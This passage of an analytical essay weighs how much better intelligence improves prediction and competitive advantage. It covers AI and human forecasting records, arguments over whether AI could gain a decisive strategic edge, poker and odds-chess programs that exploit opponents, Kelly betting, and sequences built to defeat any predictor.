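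These limits apply much more to details than to averages. In the example of *x*² − 1.9, even a crude measurement is enough to establish that the value stays between −2 and 2. An agent that knows only the odds can still plan around them. A casino, for example, can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with one zero it keeps an average of 2.7% of all the money bet.

### How much room is there above the best forecasters?

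Heninger could calculate a limit because he knew the rule by which the ball moves. Nobody has such a rule for elections or wars, so estimates of how much forecasting could improve have to rely on track records. The blogger Scott Alexander (not the Alexander who proposed treating environments as voters) made such an estimate in the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, replying to Daniel Reeves, who thinks human forecasters may already be close to the limit.

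Reeves relies on a study that he, Goel and others published in 2010. They compared simple statistical models with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the models' for American football games and 6% smaller for film takings. On this view, the simple models already captured most of what could be predicted, and the rest was chance.

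Alexander replies that these percentages look small partly because of what they measure. In the football data, a model that used each team's record improved on one that used only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points. The market added another 0.4, half as much as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Sports leagues also deliberately make games unpredictable, for example by capping salaries so that no team can hire all the best players.

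Reeves and his colleagues had tested this last point by looking separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of their data. The best market's typical error in those games was 13.0 points, against 13.5 for the model that used the teams' records, so the market's advantage stayed small even when the teams were unequal.

Alexander still thinks politics is easier to predict than sport. He compares Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Good human forecasts improved on this by 0.04 in the sports data and by 0.13 on Metaculus, a forecasting site with many questions about geopolitics. This shows that the sports figures don't set a general limit. It is weaker evidence of room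 for improvement, because the gap also widens when the questions are easy for anyone to predict, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

To estimate how much forecasting could still improve, Alexander uses a scale on which random guessing scores about −20, an average person 0, professional forecasters 35 and perfect foresight about 100. He puts Samotsvety, possibly the best forecasting team in the world, at 40 to 50. He then estimates what AI would score if its lead over the best people matched each of three other leads. For each score, he imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, and calculates the probability the AI would give on average.

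| The AI's lead over the best people is as large as | Score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| the markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's lead over ordinary professionals | 65 | 56% |
| a perfect chess player's lead over the best people, if it is worth three pawns | 85 | 62% |

This is the source of his estimate that the best possible AI would improve prediction markets by 4 to 12 percentage points. The gain may be more useful than it sounds, because an average can hide much larger differences on individual questions. Suppose an AI looks at many markets priced at 50% and correctly judges that half of the events have a 64% chance and half a 36% chance. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group. The AI's average forecast for those events is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. This is a gain of only four points by Alexander's measure,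 although each of the AI's forecasts differs from the market price by 14 points.

All three comparisons rest on the assumption that the next improvement will be as large as a past or imagined one, so none of them measures a limit. Chess players may be three pawns from perfection, but this is no reason to think that forecasters are equally far from it. Alexander admits most of this, writing that AI could be much better or worse than past technologies, that Samotsvety's published record is partly an advertisement, and that some of his calculations were rough and done with increasing help from AI. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

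### AI forecasters against professionals

If people are already near the limit, AI forecasters should catch up with them and then stop improving. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict this in *AI as Normal Technology*, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) quotes at length. They think that there are few real tasks in which human limitations matter as much as they do in chess. In many others, most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because the events themselves are partly random, and trained people already come close to the minimum. They name forecasting geopolitical events such as elections as one example, and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people there, particularly people who work in teams with simple automated tools. (They make a similar prediction about persuasion.)

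By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters were close to the best human forecasters. Extending the trend in Metaculus's results to July gives a score of about 31 for the best AI systems, against 36 for top professionals. The AI score includes the estimated benefit of software that guides a model through a long research process, which Metaculus had found to improve forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The systems were gaining 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would match the professionals in about six months.

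Direct contests between people and AI gave similar results. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about 50 questions, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Luck plays a large part in such a short contest. Partway through the summer cup, the top ten included two of the ten best people from the spring and two AI systems, but Preseen's AI had fallen to 40th. It beat every human in a separate tournament on financial questions. Alexander thinks AI may be slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead in everything else, but the differences are too small to be sure of.

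*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified." For forecasting, "now-falsified" was premature in mid-2026. Both sides expected AI to reach the human level, but they disagree about what happens after that. Evidence about that may be hard to interpret, because an AI that improved market forecasts by four points might or might not count as meaningfully better. AI should also be compared with teams of people who have their own software, which is a harder standard than beating individuals in a tournament.

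One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If true, this shows that a machine that matches the best people can already make a lot of money by studying hundreds of markets a week. But the founder did not expect to repeat it, because his system had already taken most of the easy money. Its gains depended on other people's mistakes, which were limited in number.

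### Planning over years

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman extend the argument from forecasts to plans. They accept that AI will process information far better than people do, and are willing to assume that someone will build an AI with long-term goals that can pursue a strategy over several years. They doubt that such an AI would have a decisive advantage, because its rivals would be people with powerful AI tools.

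They imagine two firms that both have AI engineers and advisers. One has a human chief executive, and the other is run entirely by AI. The AI engineers help both firms a great deal, since anyone can test a program or a bridge design when it is finished. The second firm is ahead only if AI is also much better at long-term strategy, and nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until it has played out.

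Barak and Edelman expect the advantage from greater intelligence to be small. The further ahead someone tries to predict, the larger the errors become, until the most sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. Extra intelligence is useful for questions that are neither trivially easy nor hopeless. A strategy that depends on many rounds of moves and countermoves will fail if the later rounds are impossible to predict. If an AI finds a good strategy, it may be able to explain it to a human chief executive, who could then adopt it, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding one.

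The evidence consists of test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations for men who later entered various professions. Scores are in standard deviations above the average man, and earnings in thousands of Swedish kronor a year.

| Occupation | Score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
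| Economist | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher than the chief executives of large companies but earn a third as much. If running a company depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

The table also contains evidence against them. Among chief executives, both scores and earnings rise with the size of the firm, as we would expect if intelligence helps with larger and more complicated decisions. Other explanations are possible, such as large firms preferring to hire people with good degrees. All these scores lie within a narrow human range, and boards also choose leaders for their experience, contacts and ambition. We can therefore learn very little about a system far above any person by comparing men at 0.85 with men at 1.2.

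Barak and Edelman's partial answer is that nothing special need happen far above the human range. In computing, once a machine passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it can carry out any computation a more complicated machine can, given enough time and memory. They think people passed a similar threshold with language, and that individual intelligence has not been the main obstacle to human achievement since. In their example, Newton wasn't cleverer than Archimedes but had more earlier work to build on. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could have thoughts that people could never reach, however long they had. It is less reassuring in a competition, where a side can lose by taking too long to find the right plan.

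### Are people close to the limit?

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but denies that people must be near them. He cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, known as superforecasters, usually had no special knowledge of the subjects they forecast. At the end of the first year they scored 0.25 on a version of the Brier scale where lower scores are better and guessing scores 0.5, while the other participants scored 0.37. Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

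That last result is hard to explain if everyone faces the same kind of limit as Heninger's pinball player. Predicting three times as many bounces would require an enormous improvement in measurement. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more information than the others. They seem to have made better use of much the same information.

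Sotala thinks AI could go further in the same direction. He cites research suggesting that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory is limited. Computer models can already include thousands of variables. An AI could also investigate many parts of a question at once and combine the results, whereas human teams have to share what they learn by reading and writing. Despite this limitation, teams of forecasters did better than individuals with similar training.

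The contest shows that most people, but not necessarily the best forecasters, are far from the limit. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score was 0.07, where 0 is perfect. They had already removed 86% of the error that comes from guessing on those questions, and no AI could have improved on their score by more than 0.07. Other questions may leave more room for improvement. But Sotala also notes that forecasts of political events become little better than chance three to five years ahead. Nobody knows whether an AI could predict such events further ahead, and long-range forecasts matter most to Barak and Edelman's argument.

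### Correcting instead of predicting

Greater intelligence could bring substantial gains even if nobody can predict far ahead, because many goals require an agent only to notice when things are going wrong and correct them.

Suppose that Heninger's pinball player can watch the ball and nudge it back to within 0.1 mm of the planned path. The player then needs to predict only as far as the next nudge. If each bounce multiplies the error by exactly five and the player nudges the ball after every bounce, the ball is never more than 0.5 mm off course, and the player can keep this up indefinitely. With a nudge every third bounce, the error reaches 1.25 cm, which still leaves the ball on course to hit the next disk. With a nudge every fourth bounce, the error reaches 6.25 cm and the player loses control.

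This also works in real chaotic systems. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how small, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system close to a chosen repeating path. The adjustments can be small because chaos amplifies deliberate changes as well as accidental ones.

Heninger points out that professional pinball players mostly avoid the part of the table where the ball is unpredictable. They catch the ball on a flipper, stop it, and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict 12 bounces.

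Long-term plans can work in the same way. Barak and Edelman doubt a strategy that pays off only if a company trusts its AI blindly for years. An AI chief executive could instead choose a direction, watch the results and change course every month, as human executives do. It could also prefer plans it can check early. Barak and Edelman note that engineers can test a bridge's stability before building it, even though the bridge has to stand for decades.

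Feedback also improves the predictions themselves. Sotala describes a professor who used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market. He was largely right, but the government closed unproductive plants more cautiously than it had promised. Sotala argues that someone with an explicit model can add the government's caution as a fourth variable next time, while someone who relied on a vague impression wouldn't know what to change.

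Correction doesn't always require much intelligence, however. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather, and a cleverer one would hardly do better. When simple corrections are enough, a less intelligent rival can make them too. Greater intelligence helps most when it is hard to notice that something is going wrong, to work out why, or to find a part of the problem that can be made predictable. In direct competition, a small lead in any of these may be enough to win. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concedes this despite its low estimate of what superintelligence could do, and gives the example of a trading program that dominates a market by predicting five seconds further ahead than its rivals.

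Some decisions can't be undone. A government that starts a war can't go back and try something else, whereas a chess program in training can replay a position as often as its designers like. In other cases the results come too late or are too unclear to learn from. Sotala contrasts weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, with intelligence analysts, who may never find out. Limits on prediction matter most for decisions like these, and they would apply to an AI too. It might still do better than people by keeping its options open for longer.

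Correction is also harder when other agents are involved. A rival company or government may notice what an agent is doing and act to undo it, whereas a pinball doesn't resist being put back on course. The rival needn't predict far ahead either, as long as it can respond before the damage becomes permanent.

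## What does poker show about the value of modelling an opponent?

The cards in poker are a bounded problem, because a deck has only 52 of them and a computer can quickly calculate the chance that one hand will beat another. The argument that predicting other agents gives unlimited advantage is about the players. Unlike a pinball, an opponent has reasons for what she does and may hide them, so the best way to play a hand depends on who she is.

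Suppose a player holds a middling hand after the last card, the pot contains $100, and his opponent bets another $100. He can win only if she is bluffing. Calling wins him $200 if she is and loses him $100 if she isn't. If a share *b* of her bets are bluffs, calling earns him an average of 200*b* − 100(1 − *b*), or 300*b* − 100 dollars. If half her bets are bluffs, he gains an average of $50 by calling, but if only one in ten are, he loses an average of $70. He should therefore call in the first case and fold in the second, even though his cards are the same.

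Each poker player's best play depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. For example, a player who bluffs $100 to win the $100 already in the pot profits if her opponent folds more than half the time. Billings (2006), in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, placed poker at the opposite end of the range of games from chess and checkers, and described opponent modelling as one of the essential elements of high-level play. If that is right, a cleverer player may always have more to learn about a clever opponent.

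### The most that a perfect model can add

Suppose a player bluffs with exactly a third of her bets. Her opponent then earns nothing on average whether he calls or folds, so knowing her exact bluffing rate doesn't help him.

This is an instance of a general limit, which follows from the definitions of value and exploitability for a two-player zero-sum game.

1. Let *v* be the value of the game to our player. An equilibrium strategy earns him at least *v* on average against anyone.
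2. Let *e* be his opponent's exploitability. A best response to her strategy earns *v* + *e*, and no strategy earns more.
3. A perfect opponent model allows him to play the best response. Compared with equilibrium play, it therefore adds at most *e*.
4. If she plays an equilibrium strategy, *e* is zero and the model adds nothing.

His intelligence doesn't appear anywhere in this argument. However clever he is, the limit depends on her mistakes.

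The limit also applies if she changes her strategy from hand to hand, with *e* taking a new value each time. He might tempt her into a more exploitable strategy, for example by faking a weakness, but this works only if she is willing to leave equilibrium play to attack that weakness.

A perfect model here means knowing how she plays each possible hand, but not which cards she holds or how her random choices will turn out. If her face reveals her cards, her expression has to count as part of her strategy, and she is more exploitable than her betting alone suggests. The limit still holds when the game includes expressions, but *e* may be much bigger.

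### Rock-paper-scissors

The drawback of using an opponent model is easy to see in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner one coin, and an opponent chooses at random each time, throwing rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Always throwing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, earning 0.25 coins a round on average. Rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.25, so paper is the best response and the opponent's exploitability is 0.25.

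The equilibrium strategy is to throw each option at random a third of the time. On average it breaks even against everyone, including someone who always throws rock. A player can also throw paper with probability *w* and otherwise play the equilibrium strategy. Since the equilibrium part breaks even, this mixture earns an average of 0.25*w* a round against this opponent, but it loses *w* a round if the opponent switches to scissors.

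| Weight on always throwing paper | Average gain against this opponent | Average loss if the opponent switches to scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

A cautious player can bet less on the model, but still risks four coins for each coin of expected gain. If there is a chance *s* that the opponent has already switched, the player's average gain at weight *w* is *w*[0.25(1 − *s*) − *s*], which is positive only when *s* is below 20%.

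*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain that players who exploit an opponent become exploitable themselves. This is true of rock-paper-scissors, but in poker a player can sometimes exploit an opponent while taking on less of this risk.

### Programs that won without studying their opponents

The first poker programs to beat the best human players won by approximating equilibrium strategies. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Cepheus learnt by playing against itself. For every decision, it calculated how much better each alternative would have done, which researchers call regret. It then made the actions with the most accumulated regret more likely, and repeated this until very little regret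 remained.

Cepheus's strategy has an exploitability of about 0.001 big blinds a hand. (The big blind, a forced bet, is the usual unit for measuring winnings.) An opponent who knew everything about how Cepheus plays could win an average of only one big blind in every 1,000 hands, so there is practically nothing to gain by modelling it.

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, is too large for this treatment. The two-player version has about 10^161 decision points, compared with roughly 10^43 for chess, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). Programs simplify the game by grouping similar hands together and similar bet sizes together. They find an equilibrium of the simplified game and translate it back to the full game, so the resulting strategy is only approximately an equilibrium.

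Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used this approach in Libratus, which also worked out a more detailed strategy during each hand. In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand. It used the professionals' behaviour only to find and repair gaps in its own strategy. Overnight, it computed better replies to some of the bet sizes they had chosen most often, but it did not estimate how often any of them bluffed or folded.

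Billings was therefore wrong about opponent modelling, at least for the two-player game. He was right about deception, but a player can deceive without an opponent model, because an equilibrium strategy includes bluffs in proportions that make them hard to exploit.

### What equilibrium play leaves behind

Libratus could win money without an opponent model because equilibrium play in poker profits from some mistakes. Someone who folds an unbeatable hand, for example, loses money to almost any sensible strategy. Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors never profits this way, because every throw does equally well against a uniformly random player.

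Equilibrium play may win only a small part of what a weak opponent could lose. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) reports that using a model built by counting the opponent's actions won significantly more than approximate equilibrium play against weak programs in two-player limit hold'em.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) measured the difference in two simple forms of poker. Kuhn poker has three cards, and Leduc hold'em has six cards and two rounds of betting. Both games are small enough that researchers can calculate the best response to a given opponent. The figures below are average winnings per hand. The paper labels some of them chips and others big blinds, but treats the two as the same unit.

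| Game and opponent | Equilibrium play earns | A perfect model would earn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, "maniac" who almost always raises | 0.37 | 2.37 | 2.00 |
| Leduc, "calling station" who always calls | 0.64 | 1.47 | 0.83 |
| Leduc, "nit" who plays only strong hands | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Kuhn, maniac | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn, near-equilibrium player | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

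Modelling the opponent gains two units a hand against the Leduc maniac and practically nothing against the near-equilibrium player. The maniac is also easy to recognize, so much of that gain doesn't require a very sophisticated model.

AlphaExploitem is a program that learns to collect some of this difference. It extends AlphaHoldem, an earlier program that chooses how to play using only the current hand, by adding a neural network that processes every earlier hand against the same opponent. It trained against strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of older versions, and a set of deliberately flawed players such as the maniac. It was then tested against those flawed players and others it had not trained against.

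In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won an average of 1.10 units a hand from the familiar players and 1.16 from the unfamiliar ones. When the designers hid the earlier hands from it, the program won only 0.54 and 0.52. About half of its winnings therefore came from what it had learnt about each opponent during play.

The best-response figures also show how much more the program could have won. On average, a perfect model would have earned 1.53 against the familiar players and 1.92 against the unfamiliar ones, so the program collected about 72% and 60% of the possible winnings. In Kuhn poker, it won 0.38 of a possible 0.41 from the familiar players, so a perfect model of them would have added only 0.03.

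These opponents were much easier to exploit than people would be, because the designers wrote each flawed player as a table of probabilities that didn't adapt after losing. AlphaExploitem also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that it plays soundly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always throws paper also breaks even on average against a uniformly random opponent, though an opponent who noticed the pattern could win every round.

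### Exploiting an opponent safely

Safe exploitation means trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while keeping some guarantee about the worst case. According to Jeary and Turrini, Sam Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that this was impossible without giving up the value of the game, then disproved their own conjecture in 2015. The solution depends on "gifts", which are mistakes that an equilibrium strategy punishes automatically.

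Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. But suppose a new rule makes anyone who throws too late lose the round. If an opponent throws late once, the player wins a coin without needing an opponent model. He can now risk that coin by throwing paper for certain in one round, or by mixing paper into uniform play with a weight of 0.1 for ten rounds. Either way, he would still at least break even on average over the whole match. If paper wins, he has more to risk. If the opponent has noticed and switches to scissors, the player returns to uniform play once the gift is gone.

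In poker, the player also has to estimate how large a gift was without knowing everything the opponent would have done with other cards. Jeary and Turrini use a cautious calculation that assumes the opponent's unseen choices were as good as possible. They also adapt the method for programs that know only an approximate equilibrium, guaranteeing that the player does no worse than the worst case of its original strategy. This guarantee is weaker, but a program for a large game is more likely to be able to keep it.

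Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, take a different approach, in which the player sets a limit on how much it is willing to risk per hand. Their program works as follows:

1. It starts with equilibrium play and counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations.
2. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when there is strong statistical evidence for it, and then assumes the smallest difference consistent with that evidence.
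3. It calculates a good strategy for a game in which the opponent follows this model with probability *p* and is otherwise free to play as well as possible.
4. It calculates how much that strategy would lose to a best response. If the loss is within the limit, the program uses the strategy. Otherwise it tries a lower *p*.

A wrong opponent model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it can't raise the expected loss above the limit, apart from a small numerical error. The fourth step doesn't use the model.

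Li and Huang tested the program on 24 opponents in Leduc hold'em. Half made one or two isolated blunders, and half played slightly wrongly throughout. With a limit of 0.15 chips a hand, the program was earning an average of 0.209 chips a hand above the value of the game by the end of 800 hands. An older method, which doesn't fully use an exploit until it is proven to make money, earned 0.034. A player with a perfect model of each opponent would have earned 1.169, so the safe program earned 18% of the possible gain.

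Li and Huang also tried the simple mixture from the rock-paper-scissors example, playing a best response to the model half the time and equilibrium play otherwise. It earned 0.227 chips a hand, slightly more than the safe program, but could have lost up to 2.04. The safe program did nearly as well at less than a tenth of the risk because its third step looks for strategies that do well against both the model and a stronger opponent. In one case with a perfect model, that method obtained 46% of a best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. This isn't possible in rock-paper-scissors, where the gain and the risk both come entirely from throwing paper too often.

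The limit mattered most against opponents who adapted to the program. One opponent showed an obvious weakness until the program tried to exploit it, then switched to the best response. Against this opponent, the program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it. Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands in three games against opponents who adapted similarly. The expected loss never exceeded what the program had calculated in advance.

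Small mistakes were hard to confirm. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time when equilibrium play would take it 10% of the time, the program needs about 1,000 observations to be sure of the difference, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations of each kind of situation. In a separate test with 12 opponents who made small mistakes throughout, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. A better reasoner might need fewer hands if it already knew which mistakes were common. But an opponent who leaves after an hour, or changes her habits every week, may never provide enough evidence.

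### Three or more players

Equilibrium play loses its guarantee when a third player joins. In one three-player game, each person shows heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, that player pays each of them a coin. If all three match, nobody pays.

Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium in the wider sense used for larger groups, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Everyone showing tails is another. But a player who shows tails while the other two show heads loses two coins a round, even though each player's strategy belongs to some equilibrium. This player could avoid the loss by finding out which equilibrium the others are using. The exploitability limit for two players therefore doesn't carry over to larger groups, and an opponent model can be valuable even if nobody else makes a mistake.

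Two players can also combine against the third. If they secretly agree to show the same side, chosen by a fair toss each round, the third player will lose an average of one coin a round whatever he does. He could learn from an accurate model that they are cooperating, but this wouldn't help him unless he also learned the result of each toss. He would do better to persuade one of them to join him instead, so bargaining and reputation matter here in a way they don't in a two-player zero-sum game.

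Jeary and Turrini note that it is still an open question which strategy counts as optimal in zero-sum games with more than two players, even very small ones. The approach behind Libratus worked in practice anyway. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm announced Pluribus, which played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em against groups of five professionals and won by an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.025. Pluribus learnt its basic strategy by playing against itself and didn't adapt to individual opponents. Nobody has shown that its play was close to optimal, and a program that did study its opponents might have won more.

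### Winning from a lost position at chess

Chess at odds, in which one player starts without some of the usual pieces, is a much better test of the value of exploiting mistakes. A player without a queen would certainly lose to a perfect opponent, so no strategy guarantees better than a loss. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, the player therefore gives up no guarantee by trying to exploit the opponent. Equilibrium theory also doesn't help the player choose a move, because every move loses to perfect play. The player can only choose by considering which mistakes this opponent is likely to make.

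The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have built versions for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training one on games in which an earlier version gave knight odds to an engine that imitated strong human play. The new version played 18 unofficial games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing two and losing two. Komodo Dragon, a strong conventional program, had won only three of its 21 games against grandmasters at the same odds, drawing eight and losing ten.

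Lichess reports that these programs avoid exchanging pieces, even when this makes their position worse, and steer towards pawn arrangements that people have rarely seen. According to Matthew Sadler's blog, keeping up the tension matters much more in these games than playing the best moves. The programs exploit habits that most human players share, so they don't need to know much about their particular opponent.

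*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) shows that searching longer with the wrong opponent model can lead a chess program that is a queen down to reject its best traps. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find good replies, and those replies improve as the program examines more positions, until the traps no longer work against the assumed opponent. Joshi's method stops improving the opponent's replies after a small number of positions but continues to improve the program's own moves, so the assumed opponent keeps making mistakes however long the program searches. The table gives the share of games each method won against the same opponent at queen odds.

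| Positions examined per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more computation made ordinary search play worse, because it planned for an opponent much stronger than the real one. With a more realistic model of the opponent, more computation continued to help. This is some of the best evidence for the opponent argument, since the benefit of more computation depended on how the program modelled its opponent. However, the test used a single fixed opponent, and the gains were bounded because no method can win more than 100% of games. Joshi also reports that the method raised the Leela programs' ratings by about 150 points against people online.

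These programs can now beat some of the best players in the world at fast chess. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a match at knight odds by 14 to 2 and one at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, and drew at queen odds in an even faster form of the game. A knight is worth about three pawns, so the earlier example of a perfect player giving the world champion two pawns was quite modest for fast games.

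*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a March 2026 challenge in which the chess program Leela Chess Zero started without its queen and its opponents started without one knight. The first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games would win $300. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organizer gave players an extra second per move. Even then, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest fast players in the world, finished ahead, winning 20 to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which gave people many chances to make mistakes.

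People do much better against Leela at odds when they have more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games at rook odds in which the human players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five against players with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of about 2321. In fast games at the same odds against players from the world's top 50, its performance rating had been about 2909. The article estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds. The world's best players are rated above 2700, so a champion with enough time should beat Leela at rook odds.

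The extra time made the people harder to exploit, which reduced the program's advantage, but they had to play extremely well to win. The site measures accuracy by comparing each move with the choice of a strong chess program. Nobody won a slow game at rook odds with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%.

People have also found ways to exploit the knight-odds program, which itself exploits its opponents. A player writing on Lichess noticed that it follows standard opening theory even in sharp positions, where being a knight down is especially dangerous. A patient player can look for a winning line by trial and error, and the program, unlike a human opponent, may repeat the same losing moves.

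Odds chess shows that the limit set by an opponent's mistakes can be very high. Even expert players make enough mistakes at fast chess for a program to win despite starting without a rook. If people in business or politics are further from ideal play than grandmasters are at chess, the exploitability limit offers them little protection. Nobody has a way to measure how far from ideal play they are.

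### How a small advantage grows

Even a small, bounded advantage can become very valuable if the winner can reinvest the gains. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how fast a gambler's money can grow. Suppose a gambler can bet any amount on the toss of a coin at even odds, and predicts it correctly with probability *p*. If he bets a fraction *f* of his money each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*. Over many bets, his money grows at an average rate, in doublings per bet, of

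*p* log₂(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *f*)

The growth rate is greatest when *f* is 2*p* − 1. A gambler who predicts 60% of tosses correctly should bet 20% of his money each time. His growth rate is 0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8, or about 0.029 doublings a bet, which is one doubling in about 34 bets. A gambler who is always right can bet everything and double his money every time.

| Correct predictions | Best fraction to bet | Doublings per bet | Bets per doubling |
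|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0003 | 3,466 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.007 | 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.189 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.531 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.919 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Improving a gambler's accuracy from 51% to 60% makes their money grow about 100 times as fast, while improving it from 99% to 100% makes the money grow only 9% faster. The money can at most double with each bet, however intelligent the gambler is.

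The growth stops when the opponents run out of money. Suppose two gamblers each start with $1,000 and play separate groups of opponents, each group with $1 million in total. The gambler who is always right takes everything in about ten bets, while the one who is right 60% of the time typically needs about 340. Both finish with the same amount, so perfect prediction gets the money sooner but doesn't increase the total. But speed matters a great deal if both gamblers are competing for the same $1 million.

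A gambler also has to know how good his predictions are. If he is right 60% of the time but thinks he is right 70% of the time, following the formula means betting 40% of his money on each toss. Over a long series of bets that size, his money slowly shrinks, even though every bet is in his favour.

Real opponents may not stay for 340 bets. They can notice they are losing and leave, refuse larger stakes, or correct the mistake that made them predictable. The founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million on a prediction market didn't expect to repeat it. He had doubled his money almost 16 times, which would take about 540 even-money bets at 60% accuracy.

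## Does the contest between a predictor and an agent avoiding prediction have an end?

A player with a perfect model of its opponent can win only what the opponent's mistakes allow. The opponent may correct those mistakes, and the player may then need a better model to find new ones. Mathematicians have studied this contest as repeated matching pennies between computer programs, where each program picks 0 or 1 every round and the predictor wins if the picks match. Most of the results concern deterministic programs, which always make the same choice given the same history.

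### Doing the opposite of every guess

Suppose a predictor is any program that reads the symbols shown so far and always returns a guess about the next one, however much time and memory it needs. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that for every such program there is a sequence it gets wrong at every single symbol. Anyone who has the predictor's program can build the sequence:

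1. Run the predictor on an empty history and write down the opposite of its guess.
2. Run it on the history written so far, and again write down the opposite of its guess.
3. Repeat the second step forever.

A simple predictor might guess whichever symbol has come up more often, and 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so an agent avoiding prediction chooses 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the agent chooses 0, which makes a tie, and the pattern repeats. The resulting sequence of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on is easy to continue, but this predictor gets every symbol wrong.

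The sequence is also at most slightly more complex than the predictor, because a program can print it using a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing each guess. If those instructions take *c* bits, the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most *c* bits more than the predictor's, and *c* is the same for every predictor.

A predictor can't beat the evader by randomizing its guesses. Legg points out that the evader can run the predictor's program often enough to estimate the odds of each guess, then output the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor will then be right about half the time at best.

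But no computable sequence defeats every predictor, because someone who knows the program behind a sequence can run it one symbol ahead. The predictor that failed is also easy to repair. The new version predicts the sequence that defeated the old one for as long as the history matches it, and otherwise guesses as the old version would. It can learn every sequence that the old version could, and one more. The three steps then produce another sequence that defeats the new version, so there is no best predictor.

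### How complex does a good predictor have to be?

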